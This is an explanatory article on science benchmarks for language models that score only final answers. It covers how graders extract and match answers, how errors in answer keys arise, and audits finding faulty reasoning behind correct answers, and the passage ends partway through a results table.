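# Scientific benchmarks that score only the final answer, and models that are right for the wrong reasons

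## What these benchmarks test and what they leave unread

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare the scores of different models. Many benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) consist of school and university problems, often in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Most of these use final-answer scoring, in which the grader gives credit if the model's answer matches the reference answer, the one the benchmark's makers consider correct. Nobody marks the derivation, which is the written working that leads from the problem to the answer. Some papers call this working a trace or a chain of thought.

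On these benchmarks, a model can get full marks for a lucky guess or for two mistakes that cancel out. It is then right for the wrong reasons, because its answer matches the reference but its derivation does not justify that answer. This matters more in science than in a quiz, because researchers want to use the method on problems that have no reference answer yet.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SciIF* that several well-known tests, including MMLU, SciBench and BIG-Bench Hard, "often treat the derivation process as a black box". A model then loses no points for leaving assumptions unstated, applying formulas without checking that they apply, using inconsistent units or changing the meaning of a symbol partway through.

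### Three tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the oldest of the three and by far the broadest. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) to test how much a model had learned from its training text. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US graduate-school and medical licensing exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, then the leading model, scored 43.9%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

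One high-school question in MMLU asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers four choices, 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, since both ends count. In the original set-up, GPT-3 did not write any working. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters and took the highest. The "black box" criticism therefore doesn't quite fit MMLU, because that set-up produced no derivation to ignore. Many of the questions ask for a fact of history or anatomy, so they would need little working anyway.

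SciBench is a better target. Its makers, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SCIBENCH*, most of them at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that MMLU and similar tests needed only basic computation. They took 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and asked for free responses instead of a choice among options. A sample problem from physical chemistry concerns a black body, an ideal emitter of heat radiation, at 298 K. The solver must find the ratio of its energy output at 450 nm (blue light) to that at 700 nm (red light). Planck's radiation law gives the ratio as

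(λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1)

with λ₁ = 450 nm and λ₂ = 700 nm, where T is the temperature and h, c and k are physical constants. The reference answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. To get there a solver has to recall the law, set up the ratio the right way round and do the arithmetic. The best arrangement that Wang and colleagues tried, GPT-4 with worked examples and the programming language Python for its calculations, solved 43.22% of the problems.

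BIG-Bench Hard tests general reasoning, and little of it is science. Its tasks come from BIG-Bench, to which 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater, with 6,511 questions in all. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists their selection rules, which also excluded every task not scored by multiple choice or exact match. This ruled out any task that needed someone to read the working. One of the selected tasks asks for the value of logical expressions such as "not ( ( not not True ) )", which is False. Others involve dates, or a list of steps and turns on a grid. The dataset has an answer for every question but, as *How Reliable are Confidence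 Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) notes, no reasoning traces.

### Why graders settled on the answer

Researchers deliberately designed these benchmarks around final answers, which are easier to mark. Hendrycks and colleagues considered having models write free text but decided against it because such text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric. Wang and colleagues limited SciBench to textbook problems with a single numerical answer so that a program could mark them all in the same way. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) lists simple rule-based checking among the three main reasons for BIG-Bench Hard's success.

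Marking time explains much of why these benchmarks score only the final answer. MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions, so at five minutes per derivation, marking one model's work would take more than a thousand hours, and each new model would take as long again. A program can check all the answer letters against a key in moments. It also gives the same letter the same mark whoever runs it, so scores from different laboratories are comparable, whereas two professors reading the same derivation may well disagree about how serious a gap in it is.

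Wang and colleagues did have people read some of the working. They graded solutions to a separate set of 103 university exam problems using the instructors' rubrics. They also paid two students to find the faulty line in GPT-3.5's solutions to the textbook problems, and from 112 such annotations they listed ten skills that the model might lack. But the students were given only solutions with a wrong final answer.

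A right answer is still evidence of sound work, but the strength of that evidence depends on how easily the answer can be guessed. A model is very unlikely to reach 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶ by chance, but it could easily guess "False". Kazemi and colleagues point out that eight of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five.

### Four outcomes and two marks

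Final-answer scoring records whether an answer matches the reference, but not whether the derivation behind it is sound. The four possible combinations therefore receive only two marks.

| | Sound derivation | Unsound derivation |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer matches the reference** | Credit | Credit (right for the wrong reasons) |
| **Answer does not match** | No credit | No credit |

Scoring only the final answer merges the two cells in the upper row, and the black-body problem shows how a real error can end up there. Suppose a solver misremembers Planck's law and leaves out both of the "− 1" terms. The resulting formula is not Planck's law. At 298 K, though, the two exponents are about 69 and 107, and e⁶⁹ is so large that omitting the 1s changes the ratio by only roughly one part in 10³⁰. The solver gets 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶ and full credit. For a source at 30,000 K, the same formula gives a ratio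 of about 6.2 instead of the correct 4.7. Anyone who meant to use the solver's formula for hot stars could not learn of the error from the original mark.

Careful people also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Suzgun and colleagues wrote worked examples to show models how to reason through BIG-Bench Hard, and Schaeffer and colleagues found logical errors in the examples for at least three tasks. One example multiplies −41 by −3, but then replaces −41 with −61 without explanation and gives the product of −61 and −3 as 123, when it is 183. The correct answer to the problem is 123, so a grader who looked only at the last line would have passed the example. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections.

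Schaeffer and colleagues then replaced the reasoning in the worked examples with nonsense but kept the right answers. One example claimed that "not not True" reduces to "not True" because English does not permit multiple negatives. Given these examples, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, had an average accuracy close to what it achieved with valid examples and higher than what it achieved with examples that contained no reasoning. The result covers only one old model and the prompts it was given, and it does not show how often Codex's own derivations were unsound. But it is evidence against the idea that a good score on such a test must come from good logic.

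Scoring only the final answer also fails to separate sound from unsound reasoning among the answers marked wrong. A sound derivation can be marked wrong if the reference answer is itself wrong, or if the grader does not accept the form of a correct answer. This unfairly lowers the model's score, but it is less dangerous to people who rely on the score than giving credit for unsound reasoning.

### An older complaint

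Teachers faced both problems long before language models existed, and a twelve-year-old called Benny encountered both. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes his work in Individually Prescribed Instruction, a programme in which pupils worked alone through printed units and moved on after scoring at least 80% on a test. An aide marked the tests from an answer key. Benny was ahead of most of his class, and his teacher thought he was one of her best mathematics pupils.

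When Erlwanger talked to Benny, he found that Benny converted fractions to decimals by adding the numerator and denominator and then placing a decimal point. So 2/10 became 1.2 and 400/400 became 8.00. Benny knew that this rule gave the same decimal for 4/11 and 11/4, and it did not bother him. To multiply or add decimals, he worked on the digits as whole numbers and then gave the answer as many decimal places as there were in the whole problem. This procedure is correct for multiplication, and it gave him .024 for .2 × .3 × .4, but for addition it gave him .07 for .3 + .4. A test containing only multiplication problems would not have revealed his difficulties.

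When Benny scored below 80%, he also looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. He resented the key, with some reason, because it listed only one form of each answer, so the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2. From this he mistakenly concluded that his other rejected answers were probably right too. Erlwanger gave him eight weeks of remedial work, but five weeks after it ended, Benny again added .3 and .4 and got .07.

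Erlwanger concluded that the programme's tests rewarded "correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained". The case study covers only one child, Benny, and Erlwanger also blames factors other than the marking, above all that Benny hardly ever discussed mathematics with anyone. Still, it shows that a learner can pass tests for years using plainly false rules, even when supervised by a teacher who thinks well of him.

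Science teachers worked out a practical remedy, the two-tier test, in which a pupil answers a question, then picks a reason from a list, and gets credit only if both are correct. Researchers developed it from the 1980s, building on Pinchas Tamir's 1971 proposal that pupils justify their choices in multiple-choice tests. Treagust's *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching* sets out the design. One item states that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can serve as a heat-resistant lining for furnaces. This is true because of the strong ionic forces in the compound's lattice. A pupil who ticks "true" but chooses strong covalent bonds as the reason gets no credit. Someone guessing blindly gets the true-or-false part right half the time, but both parts right only one time in eight.

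Most of the wrong reasons on the list are mistakes that pupils made in interviews or in their own written explanations. Treagust reports that one such test, given to 915 fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds who had just studied the chemistry it covered, revealed 18 misconceptions, each held by at least a tenth of them. Good items take a long time to write, but marking them takes no longer than marking other multiple-choice questions. Treagust and Chandrasegaran, in *Assessment of students' conceptual understandings in science*, describe how researchers in Taiwan used such tests on national samples. Examiners can therefore ask for reasons on a large scale, at least when they know in advance which wrong reasons to expect.

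*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) brought that phrase to language technology. It studied programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A program can get this right by answering yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. But this crude rule also gives the answer yes when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", and the correct answer is then no. In the standard training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, so learning a better rule would have improved a program's results on that data very little.

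McCoy and colleagues trained four models on those data, including BERT, one of the best of its day. All four scored well on the standard test. On new sentences where the crude rules fail, most of their scores were below 10%, while random guessing would give 50%. The models wrote no derivations, so the researchers had to infer the bad reasons from the pattern of errors.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

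Models have much less room to improve on these benchmarks than they once did. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by January 2025. A month later, Kazemi and colleagues reported that they had also passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and that the latest model reports no longer included the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, removed GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, from its main index because models had saturated it.

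Scoring only the final answer counts a correct answer the same whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound, and this has become a bigger problem as scores have risen. When GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, most of its answers were wrong, and the score was informative enough. At 95%, nearly every answer is correct, and the score doesn't show how many of them rest on sound reasoning.

Benchmark makers have mostly responded by writing harder questions and marking them the same way. Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard with more difficult ones and removed shortcuts where they could, but still checked answers automatically. One of the new tasks gives the model someone else's derivation and asks for the first mistaken step, and the grader checks the step number.

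The most prominent successor is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues gathered 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand specialists and rejected any that the leading models could already answer. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest want a short exact answer. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3% and that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026, compared with about 90% for human experts in their own fields. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on HLE-Diamond, a knowledge and reasoning test with HLE in its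 name, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second.

HLE comes closer than earlier benchmarks to providing what someone would need to check a model's derivations. Every question has a detailed solution written by its author, and the standard prompt tells the model to explain its reasoning before answering. But the judge, a language model that grades another model's output, only compares the final answer with the reference, so the reasoning does not affect the score. In their instructions to question writers, Phan and colleagues advise changing a question if a model answers it correctly with faulty reasoning, for example by altering the number of options, to make such false positives less likely.

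## How a worked solution becomes a mark

A grading program marks a solution by finding the answer in the model's output and comparing it with the reference answer. It keeps only a letter, a word or a number, discards the rest of the output, and records whether the answer matches. The rules for finding and comparing answers differ between benchmarks, and they affect which mistakes go unnoticed and which correct answers are marked wrong.

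### Matching a letter or a word

MMLU has the simplest rule, which is that a program compares the model's letter with the key. In the original set-up, that letter was the one GPT-3 rated most probable. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 0.28 and each of the others 0.24 gets the same mark as a model that gives the right letter 0.99. The mark doesn't record the near-tie, which was the only sign that the first model was more or less guessing. Newer models usually write some working before they choose, but a program then picks the letter out of the text and ignores the rest.

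Models that imitate the worked examples for BIG-Bench Hard end their reasoning with a set phrase that announces the answer. The program checks whether the text after that phrase is identical to the reference. Consider "not ( ( not not True ) )" again. A sound derivation works outwards: "not True" is False, "not not True" is True, and the "not" outside the brackets makes the whole expression False. A model could also misread "not not True" as "not True", which is False, and then forget the outer "not". The two mistakes cancel out, and the program marks the answer correct because it compares only the word "False". It will mark "false" or "It is False" wrong unless it tidies the text first.

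### Matching a number

SciBench needs a looser rule because correct solutions to a physics problem may be rounded differently. Every textbook answer is a single number, so Wang and colleagues either kept only the first part of a multi-part problem or made each part a separate problem. They converted exact expressions to decimals, so that √2/π became 0.450, and stored the unit in a separate field. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, a program extracts it, and the answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference. An unjustified approximation therefore does not affect the mark if it changes the result by less than 5%.

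Wang and colleagues also treat powers of ten as part of the unit, to avoid numbers too large or too small for the software. If the answer is 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m, the reference answer is 2.2 and the unit is "10⁻³¹ m".

One SciBench problem asks for the energy of a photon with a wavelength of 100 picometres. The solver multiplies Planck's constant by the speed of light and divides by the wavelength in metres, which gives 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁵ J. The reference answer is 2 and the unit is 10⁻¹⁵ J, so a model passes with any number from 1.9 to 2.1. The comparison leaves out the formula, the constants, the conversion to metres, the power of ten and the joule.

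The prompts in the paper's Appendix C tell the model that the problem will specify the unit and that the answer should leave it out. The model therefore never has to state what its number measures. The unit is also a hint, because a solver who knows that the answer is in joules can rule out any formula that does not give an energy. If the unit includes the power of ten, the solver also knows roughly how large the answer is. Someone who forgot to convert picometres to metres would get 1.99 × 10⁻²⁷ J, but could see that the unit was 10⁻¹⁵ J, write 1.99 and be marked correct. The benchmark's makers could prevent this by leaving the power of ten out of the prompt and restoring it before the comparison, but their paper mentions no such step.

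The paper prints what looks like an example of this, GPT-4's attempt at the black-body problem, for which the correct ratio is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. The last step of the working gives a ratio of about 4.39, but the final answer below it is 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. None of the printed steps produces the factor of 10⁻¹⁶, so it may well have come from the unit field. The answer was wrong anyway, but if the digits had come out as 2.10, a derivation wrong by sixteen powers of ten would have been marked correct.

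Correct answers can fail under the same rule. In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 580 SciBench problems, and it solved 75.2%. Graduate students who reviewed its errors classed 35.7% of them as mismatches of scale, generally answers more than 100 times too large or too small, and blamed the model's handling of units and exponents. In one of their examples, the model answered 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the key has 2.6. But if the key kept its power of ten in the unit field, a model that wrote out the full correct value would produce this mismatch, so some of these errors may be correct answers.

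The prompt also specifies three digits after the decimal point. One problem involves converting a gas constant to SI units, and its reference answer is 0.0000226, so a model that followed the instruction would have to answer 0.000.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each failed solution along with the correct one and asked it which of their ten skills was missing. One of the ten is identifying assumptions, but a solution that made a bad assumption and still came within 5% of the reference answer was not counted, because it was marked correct.

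GPT-3.5's diagnoses were not very reliable either. Human annotators checked 151 of them and agreed with 123. In one example from the paper, the problem was to find the wavelength of an electron travelling at 1% of the speed of light. GPT-3.5 attributed the wrong answer to using the relativistic formula for momentum, but at that speed the formula changes the momentum by only about one part in 20,000. The actual mistake was an arithmetic error that made the momentum 30 times too large.

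### How much of a score can be luck

Some credited answers are guesses, and on a multiple-choice test it is easy to estimate how many. Suppose a model truly solves a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, and each question has n options. One guess in n will be right, so the score is

k + (1 − k)/n

With k = 0.6 and n = 4, the score is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.70. Guesses account for 0.10 of that, so one in seven credited answers is a guess.

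Numerical answers are harder to guess, but a solver that already knows the power of ten can still get some right by chance. SciBench accepts answers within 5% of the correct value, which covers about 4% of the range from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, so a blind guess at the digits would succeed about one time in 23. The table shows what happens to a model that truly solves 60% of the problems.

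| Type of answer | Score | Credited answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.80 | 1 in 4 |
| Four options | 0.70 | 1 in 7 |
| Ten options | 0.64 | 1 in 16 |
| A number within 5%, power of ten known | 0.62 | about 1 in 35 |

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of k from a published score: k = (n × score − 1)/(n − 1). GPT-3's score of 43.9% on MMLU gives a k of about 25%, so about four in ten of its credited answers could have been guesses. A score of 95% gives a k of about 93%, and fewer than one in 50 credited answers would be a guess.

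Blind guessing is therefore a minor problem for today's leading models. But models seldom guess blindly. A model that can always rule out two of the four options has an even chance on the questions it can't solve, and with k = 0.6 it would score 0.80. A model could also do worse than chance on those questions if the question writers designed a wrong option to catch a common mistake. More importantly, the estimate of k includes every correct answer that was not a blind guess, even if the model reached it by a bad argument.

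### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer fails sound work, and it also gives credit to any model that makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. One SciBench problem gives the probability of event A as 0.8, of event B as 0.5, and of at least one of them as 0.9, and asks for the probability of both. The correct answer is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4, which is what GPT-5.2 answered. The key gives 0.9, which is impossible because the probability of both events cannot exceed the 0.5 probability of B.

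Zhang and colleagues found this error in their review, and also found problems that can't be solved as printed because they need data from an earlier exercise. Another problem asks about air pressure at an altitude of 11 km. Their system twice got about 0.27 atmospheres, but the answer key gives 0.72. They attribute the difference to unstated assumptions. A simpler explanation is that the key gives the drop from 1 atmosphere at the ground, which would be about 0.73.

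A wrong answer key can mislead the reviewers too. In another problem, as the paper prints it, someone throws a ball upwards at 20 m/s, and the solver has to find when it lands. The time is 2 × 20/9.8, or about 4.1 seconds, and the model answered 4.04. But the key has 0.68, so the reviewers counted the answer as an error and suggested that the model had used the Moon's gravity, which would have given almost 25 seconds. This is a reason to treat their breakdown of GPT-5.2's errors with caution.

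Specialists who write harder questions also make mistakes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 multi-step physics questions from HLE. For 16, the reference answer was wrong or made no physical sense. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it loses the mark however well it reasons.

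MMLU has the same problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a subset of the questions that people checked by hand, tracing them to their original sources where they could. They found too many errors to ignore, and the errors were hard to fix automatically, even after people had labelled each one by type.

Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 95%. A model that scores 99% must have given most of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because they were in its training data.

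The largest of these reviews suggests that faulty tests now account for most of the apparent failures in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, most of them at Yale, review material in their own subfields from six benchmarks. The reviewers traced 308 apparent errors to a faulty question or answer key, a grader that rejected a correct answer, or the model. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol for most of the benchmarks.

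| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not known | 2 |
| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The model was at fault in only 19 cases, or about 6%. It was not at fault on any of the 74 PRISM-Physics questions it had apparently failed on every attempt.

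The 86 faulty HLE questions come from a set of 202, a much higher rate than the 16 in 99 that Yeadon and colleagues report. The rates differ partly because Ansari and colleagues also count questions that are ambiguous or leave out a necessary assumption. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of the 90 questions in their main study, mostly for faults of that kind, and corrected the key for another 14, a total of 25 in 90.

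Correcting the tests raised scores a great deal, but the before and after figures are not always comparable. GPT-5.6-Sol's average on the HLE physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the second figure covers only the 116 questions that remained. The comparison is more reliable for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, because the reviewers repaired 29 of its 50 questions, dropped only one, and used the same grader throughout. The score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

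For four of the six benchmarks, including HLE, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. This was a sensible way to save the experts' time, but it meant they could find sound work that had been marked wrong without checking whether the answers that passed deserved to.

By October 2026, models' answers were exposing errors in the solutions used to mark them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. The researchers gave them to AI agents, which are models equipped with tools such as web search and a computer for running code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but the researchers consulted the experts who had contributed those problems and found subtle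 errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected the errors, all of Astra's answers to those problems matched.

When a very strong model's answer doesn't match the key, the key is often more likely to be wrong than the model. Suppose the model gets 2% of the problems wrong and the experts who wrote the key get 6% wrong. If these errors are independent, about three in four mismatches come from the experts' errors.

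Chandra and colleagues marked only the final answers. Astra produced about 920,000 tokens (word fragments) over the 50 problems, or some 18,000 per problem, and its mark on each depended on a few numbers at the end. The corrections to the answer key also came from looking into mismatches, so a wrong key that matched a wrong answer would probably have gone unnoticed. This probably didn't happen often, because two solvers will rarely reach the same long decimal by accident, but it could happen if both relied on the same faulty formula from the literature.

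### Correct answers in an unexpected form

A model can also lose a mark by writing a correct answer differently from the key. In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface with a rope around them, and a fourth rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), while the key has √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. PHYBench's grader measures how much editing is needed to turn one expression into the other, and Ansari and colleagues report that it scored the model's answer zero.

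Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem by turning formulas into numbers. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, convert to photons in a solid. The researchers added values for quantities such as the strength of the interaction and the axion's speed, and asked for the rate at two masses. For some problems they also supplied unneeded values, so that the list would not reveal which quantities belong in the formula. A program can then compare the numbers without having to work out whether two formulas are equivalent.

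But this method discards the formula, so a wrong formula passes if it gives the right values for the chosen inputs. Planck's law without its "− 1" terms would pass at 298 K. Some problems are also hard to convert. The only one that Astra failed requires a differential equation that generates a given curve, and the researchers warn that its marking needs special attention.

Numerical answers can also depend on conventions. One CritPt problem is to find the lowest energy of a magnetic system, but its wording doesn't specify which of two common ways of writing the spins it uses. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Chandra and colleagues found two similar gaps in their problems after the final runs, and changed their answer key to allow for the conventions the agents had chosen.

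### Checkers trained to recognise equivalent answers

The other approach is to have a language model decide whether two answers are equivalent. Some researchers use a general-purpose model, as in HLE, while others train a smaller one for the task. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains one for mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science questions.

They first collected more than 100,000 answers from eight models. To make the task harder, they also had models rewrite reference answers in other forms. A mathematical answer might appear factored or expanded, as a fraction or a decimal, or with one trigonometric expression in place of another. In physics, the unit might change from kilometres to metres. In chemistry, "ethanol" might become "EtOH", the formula C₂H₅OH, or CCO, which is the same molecule in a notation for computers.

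Deciding which forms are equivalent takes some knowledge of the subject. The instructions for rewriting also give "polar protic solvent" as a form of "ethanol", but water is a polar protic solvent too. At least two people with a degree therefore judged each answer in the test set, and Zheng and colleagues kept only the answers on which these judges agreed. The test has 2,500 items, 500 from each field.

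The researchers then trained two small models, first on short examples of reasoning about whether two answers match, and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The models were rewarded for correct verdicts and penalized for excessive length. The larger of the two judged 86.3% of the test items correctly, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5, a much larger general model from 2025. In physics, the larger checker scored 79.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.6%. On the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics, GPT-5 scored below 50%.

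Zheng and colleagues chose test items on which other models had disagreed, so a checker should make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. Their results are still a reason to be cautious about small differences between benchmark scores when a language model does the marking.

A better checker of this kind would have given full credit for the rope tension, but it would not have detected a mistake in the derivation. It has access to the working, since responses in the test average nearly 3,000 tokens, against about 25 for the reference answers, and many contain a good deal of reasoning. But each item has a single label, true or false, which records whether the response's answer is equivalent to the reference. The checker reasons before it gives a verdict, but it is trained to reason about whether the two answers match. If it rejected a response with a correct final answer because the third line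 was false, the label would count that verdict as an error, and during training the checker would lose its reward.

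## Faulty steps behind correct answers, and how often they occur

A step error is a false statement or invalid inference at an identifiable point in a derivation. It often leads to a wrong final answer, so a grader that checks only the answer catches it indirectly. But a derivation can also contain a step error and still end with the correct answer. To find out how often this happens, several groups of researchers have had people read the derivations behind correct answers. They found errors in from 3% to more than 80% of them, depending on the problems, the models and what counted as an error.

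### How a correct answer survives a false step

Two errors can cancel and leave a correct final answer. Yeadon and colleagues, who reviewed the HLE physics questions, also checked models' derivations. One question asked for the higher central charge of a theory made of two parts. This quantity helps to classify certain quantum theories. The model's formula for each part contained the same unwanted factor, which could only be 1 or −1. Combining the parts multiplied this factor by itself, which always gives 1, so the final expression was correct even though the formula for either part alone could have the wrong sign.

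Sometimes the question asks for so little that the error can't affect the answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the problem was to write the cube root of 2 in the form a + 1/(b + 1/(c + ...)), using only whole numbers, and find b. The model correctly showed that b is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, but it gave this sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, which didn't matter because b is 3 in both cases. If the problem had asked for c, the model's figure would have led to 3 instead of the correct 1.

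A bad method can also happen to give the right answer for the numbers in a particular problem. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions the old joke of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both 6s. Crossing out both 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

The error may be in a side remark. Another HLE question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab whose properties change over time. The model treated the transmitted wave as a simpler kind of wave than it is, so it described the phase (the timing of the peaks and troughs) incorrectly. The amplitude was right, and the question didn't ask about the phase.

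A model may also make a false statement and later correct it. In a question about quantum channels, which describe mathematically how quantum states change, one model gave a channel's Choi rank, a measure of its complexity, as 1. Several steps later it worked out that the rank was d, the dimension of the system, and went on to reach the correct formula.

A single solution can combine several faults. Mang and colleagues describe one, for an olympiad problem that asks for all pairs of functions f and g satisfying a complicated equation. The answer is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model tried two other pairs, which failed, then proposed the correct pair without explaining where it came from and tested it only for n = 1. To show that no other pair works, it put its own pair back into the equation, miscalculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, and concluded that the equation did not hold. That calculation,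 if correct, would have ruled out the model's own answer. The model still gave the pair as its final answer, which matched the reference.

Models can also guess an answer or find it by trial and error without writing anything false, but that is a different problem from an error in a step.

### The first counts

In an early count reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers read one model's answers to 100 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 20 questions from each of five difficulty levels. They estimated that 8% of the model's correct answers had incorrect or incomplete reasoning behind them. The share was under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, though each of these two figures comes from at most 20 answers.

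The researchers also let the model try each problem 256 times. On some problems, the most common answer was wrong and only one attempt was correct. About 30% of those correct attempts had faulty reasoning. A benchmark that gives credit if any one of many attempts is correct will therefore accept more correct answers with faulty reasoning than a benchmark that allows one attempt.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran a larger audit at DeepMind using GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. For each of ten models, raters read solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly. The raters used a reference solution to help them find the first major mistake, meaning a step that gave incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

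In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12, which is right, but it justified the second multiplication with the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

The lowest share of correct answers with faulty steps was 3.4%, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work. The highest was 19.8%, for a model rewarded in training only for correct final answers. The share was 11.4% for another model, trained to imitate worked solutions. Scoring only the final answers would hardly have separated these two models, since the first got 23.5% of its answers wrong and the second 22.3%.

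But the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. For the model at 19.8%, both raters found an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. For the model at 11.4%, those figures were 4.8% and 18.0%, so the difference between the models is less certain than it appears from the averages.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) moved beyond mathematics in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, using a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake. They had PaLM 2, a Google model, write step-by-step solutions to five tasks from BIG-Bench. For four of these tasks, at least three people looked for the first mistake in each solution. In one example, where the model sorts four words alphabetically, its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but the final answer includes the word in its proper place.

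The highest rate was for logical deduction, in which the solver works out the order of several objects from clues. The sample had 300 solutions, 255 with wrong answers and 45 with correct ones, and the annotators found a mistake in 294. Tyen and colleagues don't report how many of the 294 had correct answers, but at least 39 must have, because only 255 solutions had wrong answers. So at least 87% of the 45 correct answers had a faulty derivation.

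Tyen and colleagues deliberately included many wrong answers because they wanted to collect mistakes, so the total of 294 out of 300 doesn't show how often PaLM 2 went wrong in general. Including them doesn't distort the share of correct answers that had faulty steps, provided the 45 correct answers were selected at random. But 45 is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which PaLM 2 was known to do badly.

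The same subtraction gives a minimum of 11 out of 45 correct answers with faulty steps for word sorting, and 5 out of 45 for tracking swapped objects. For bracket completion, which a program marked, the minimum is 146 out of 482. The subtraction gives no minimum for arithmetic, because the annotators found mistakes in only 238 solutions although 255 answers were wrong. At least 17 of those wrong answers came from solutions in which the annotators marked no mistake.

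*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison between levels of difficulty. It contains solutions to problems from four test sets, written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution. The table covers only the half of the solutions that had correct final answers.

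| Test set | Level | Correct answers | With a step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Primary school | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | High-school competitions | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
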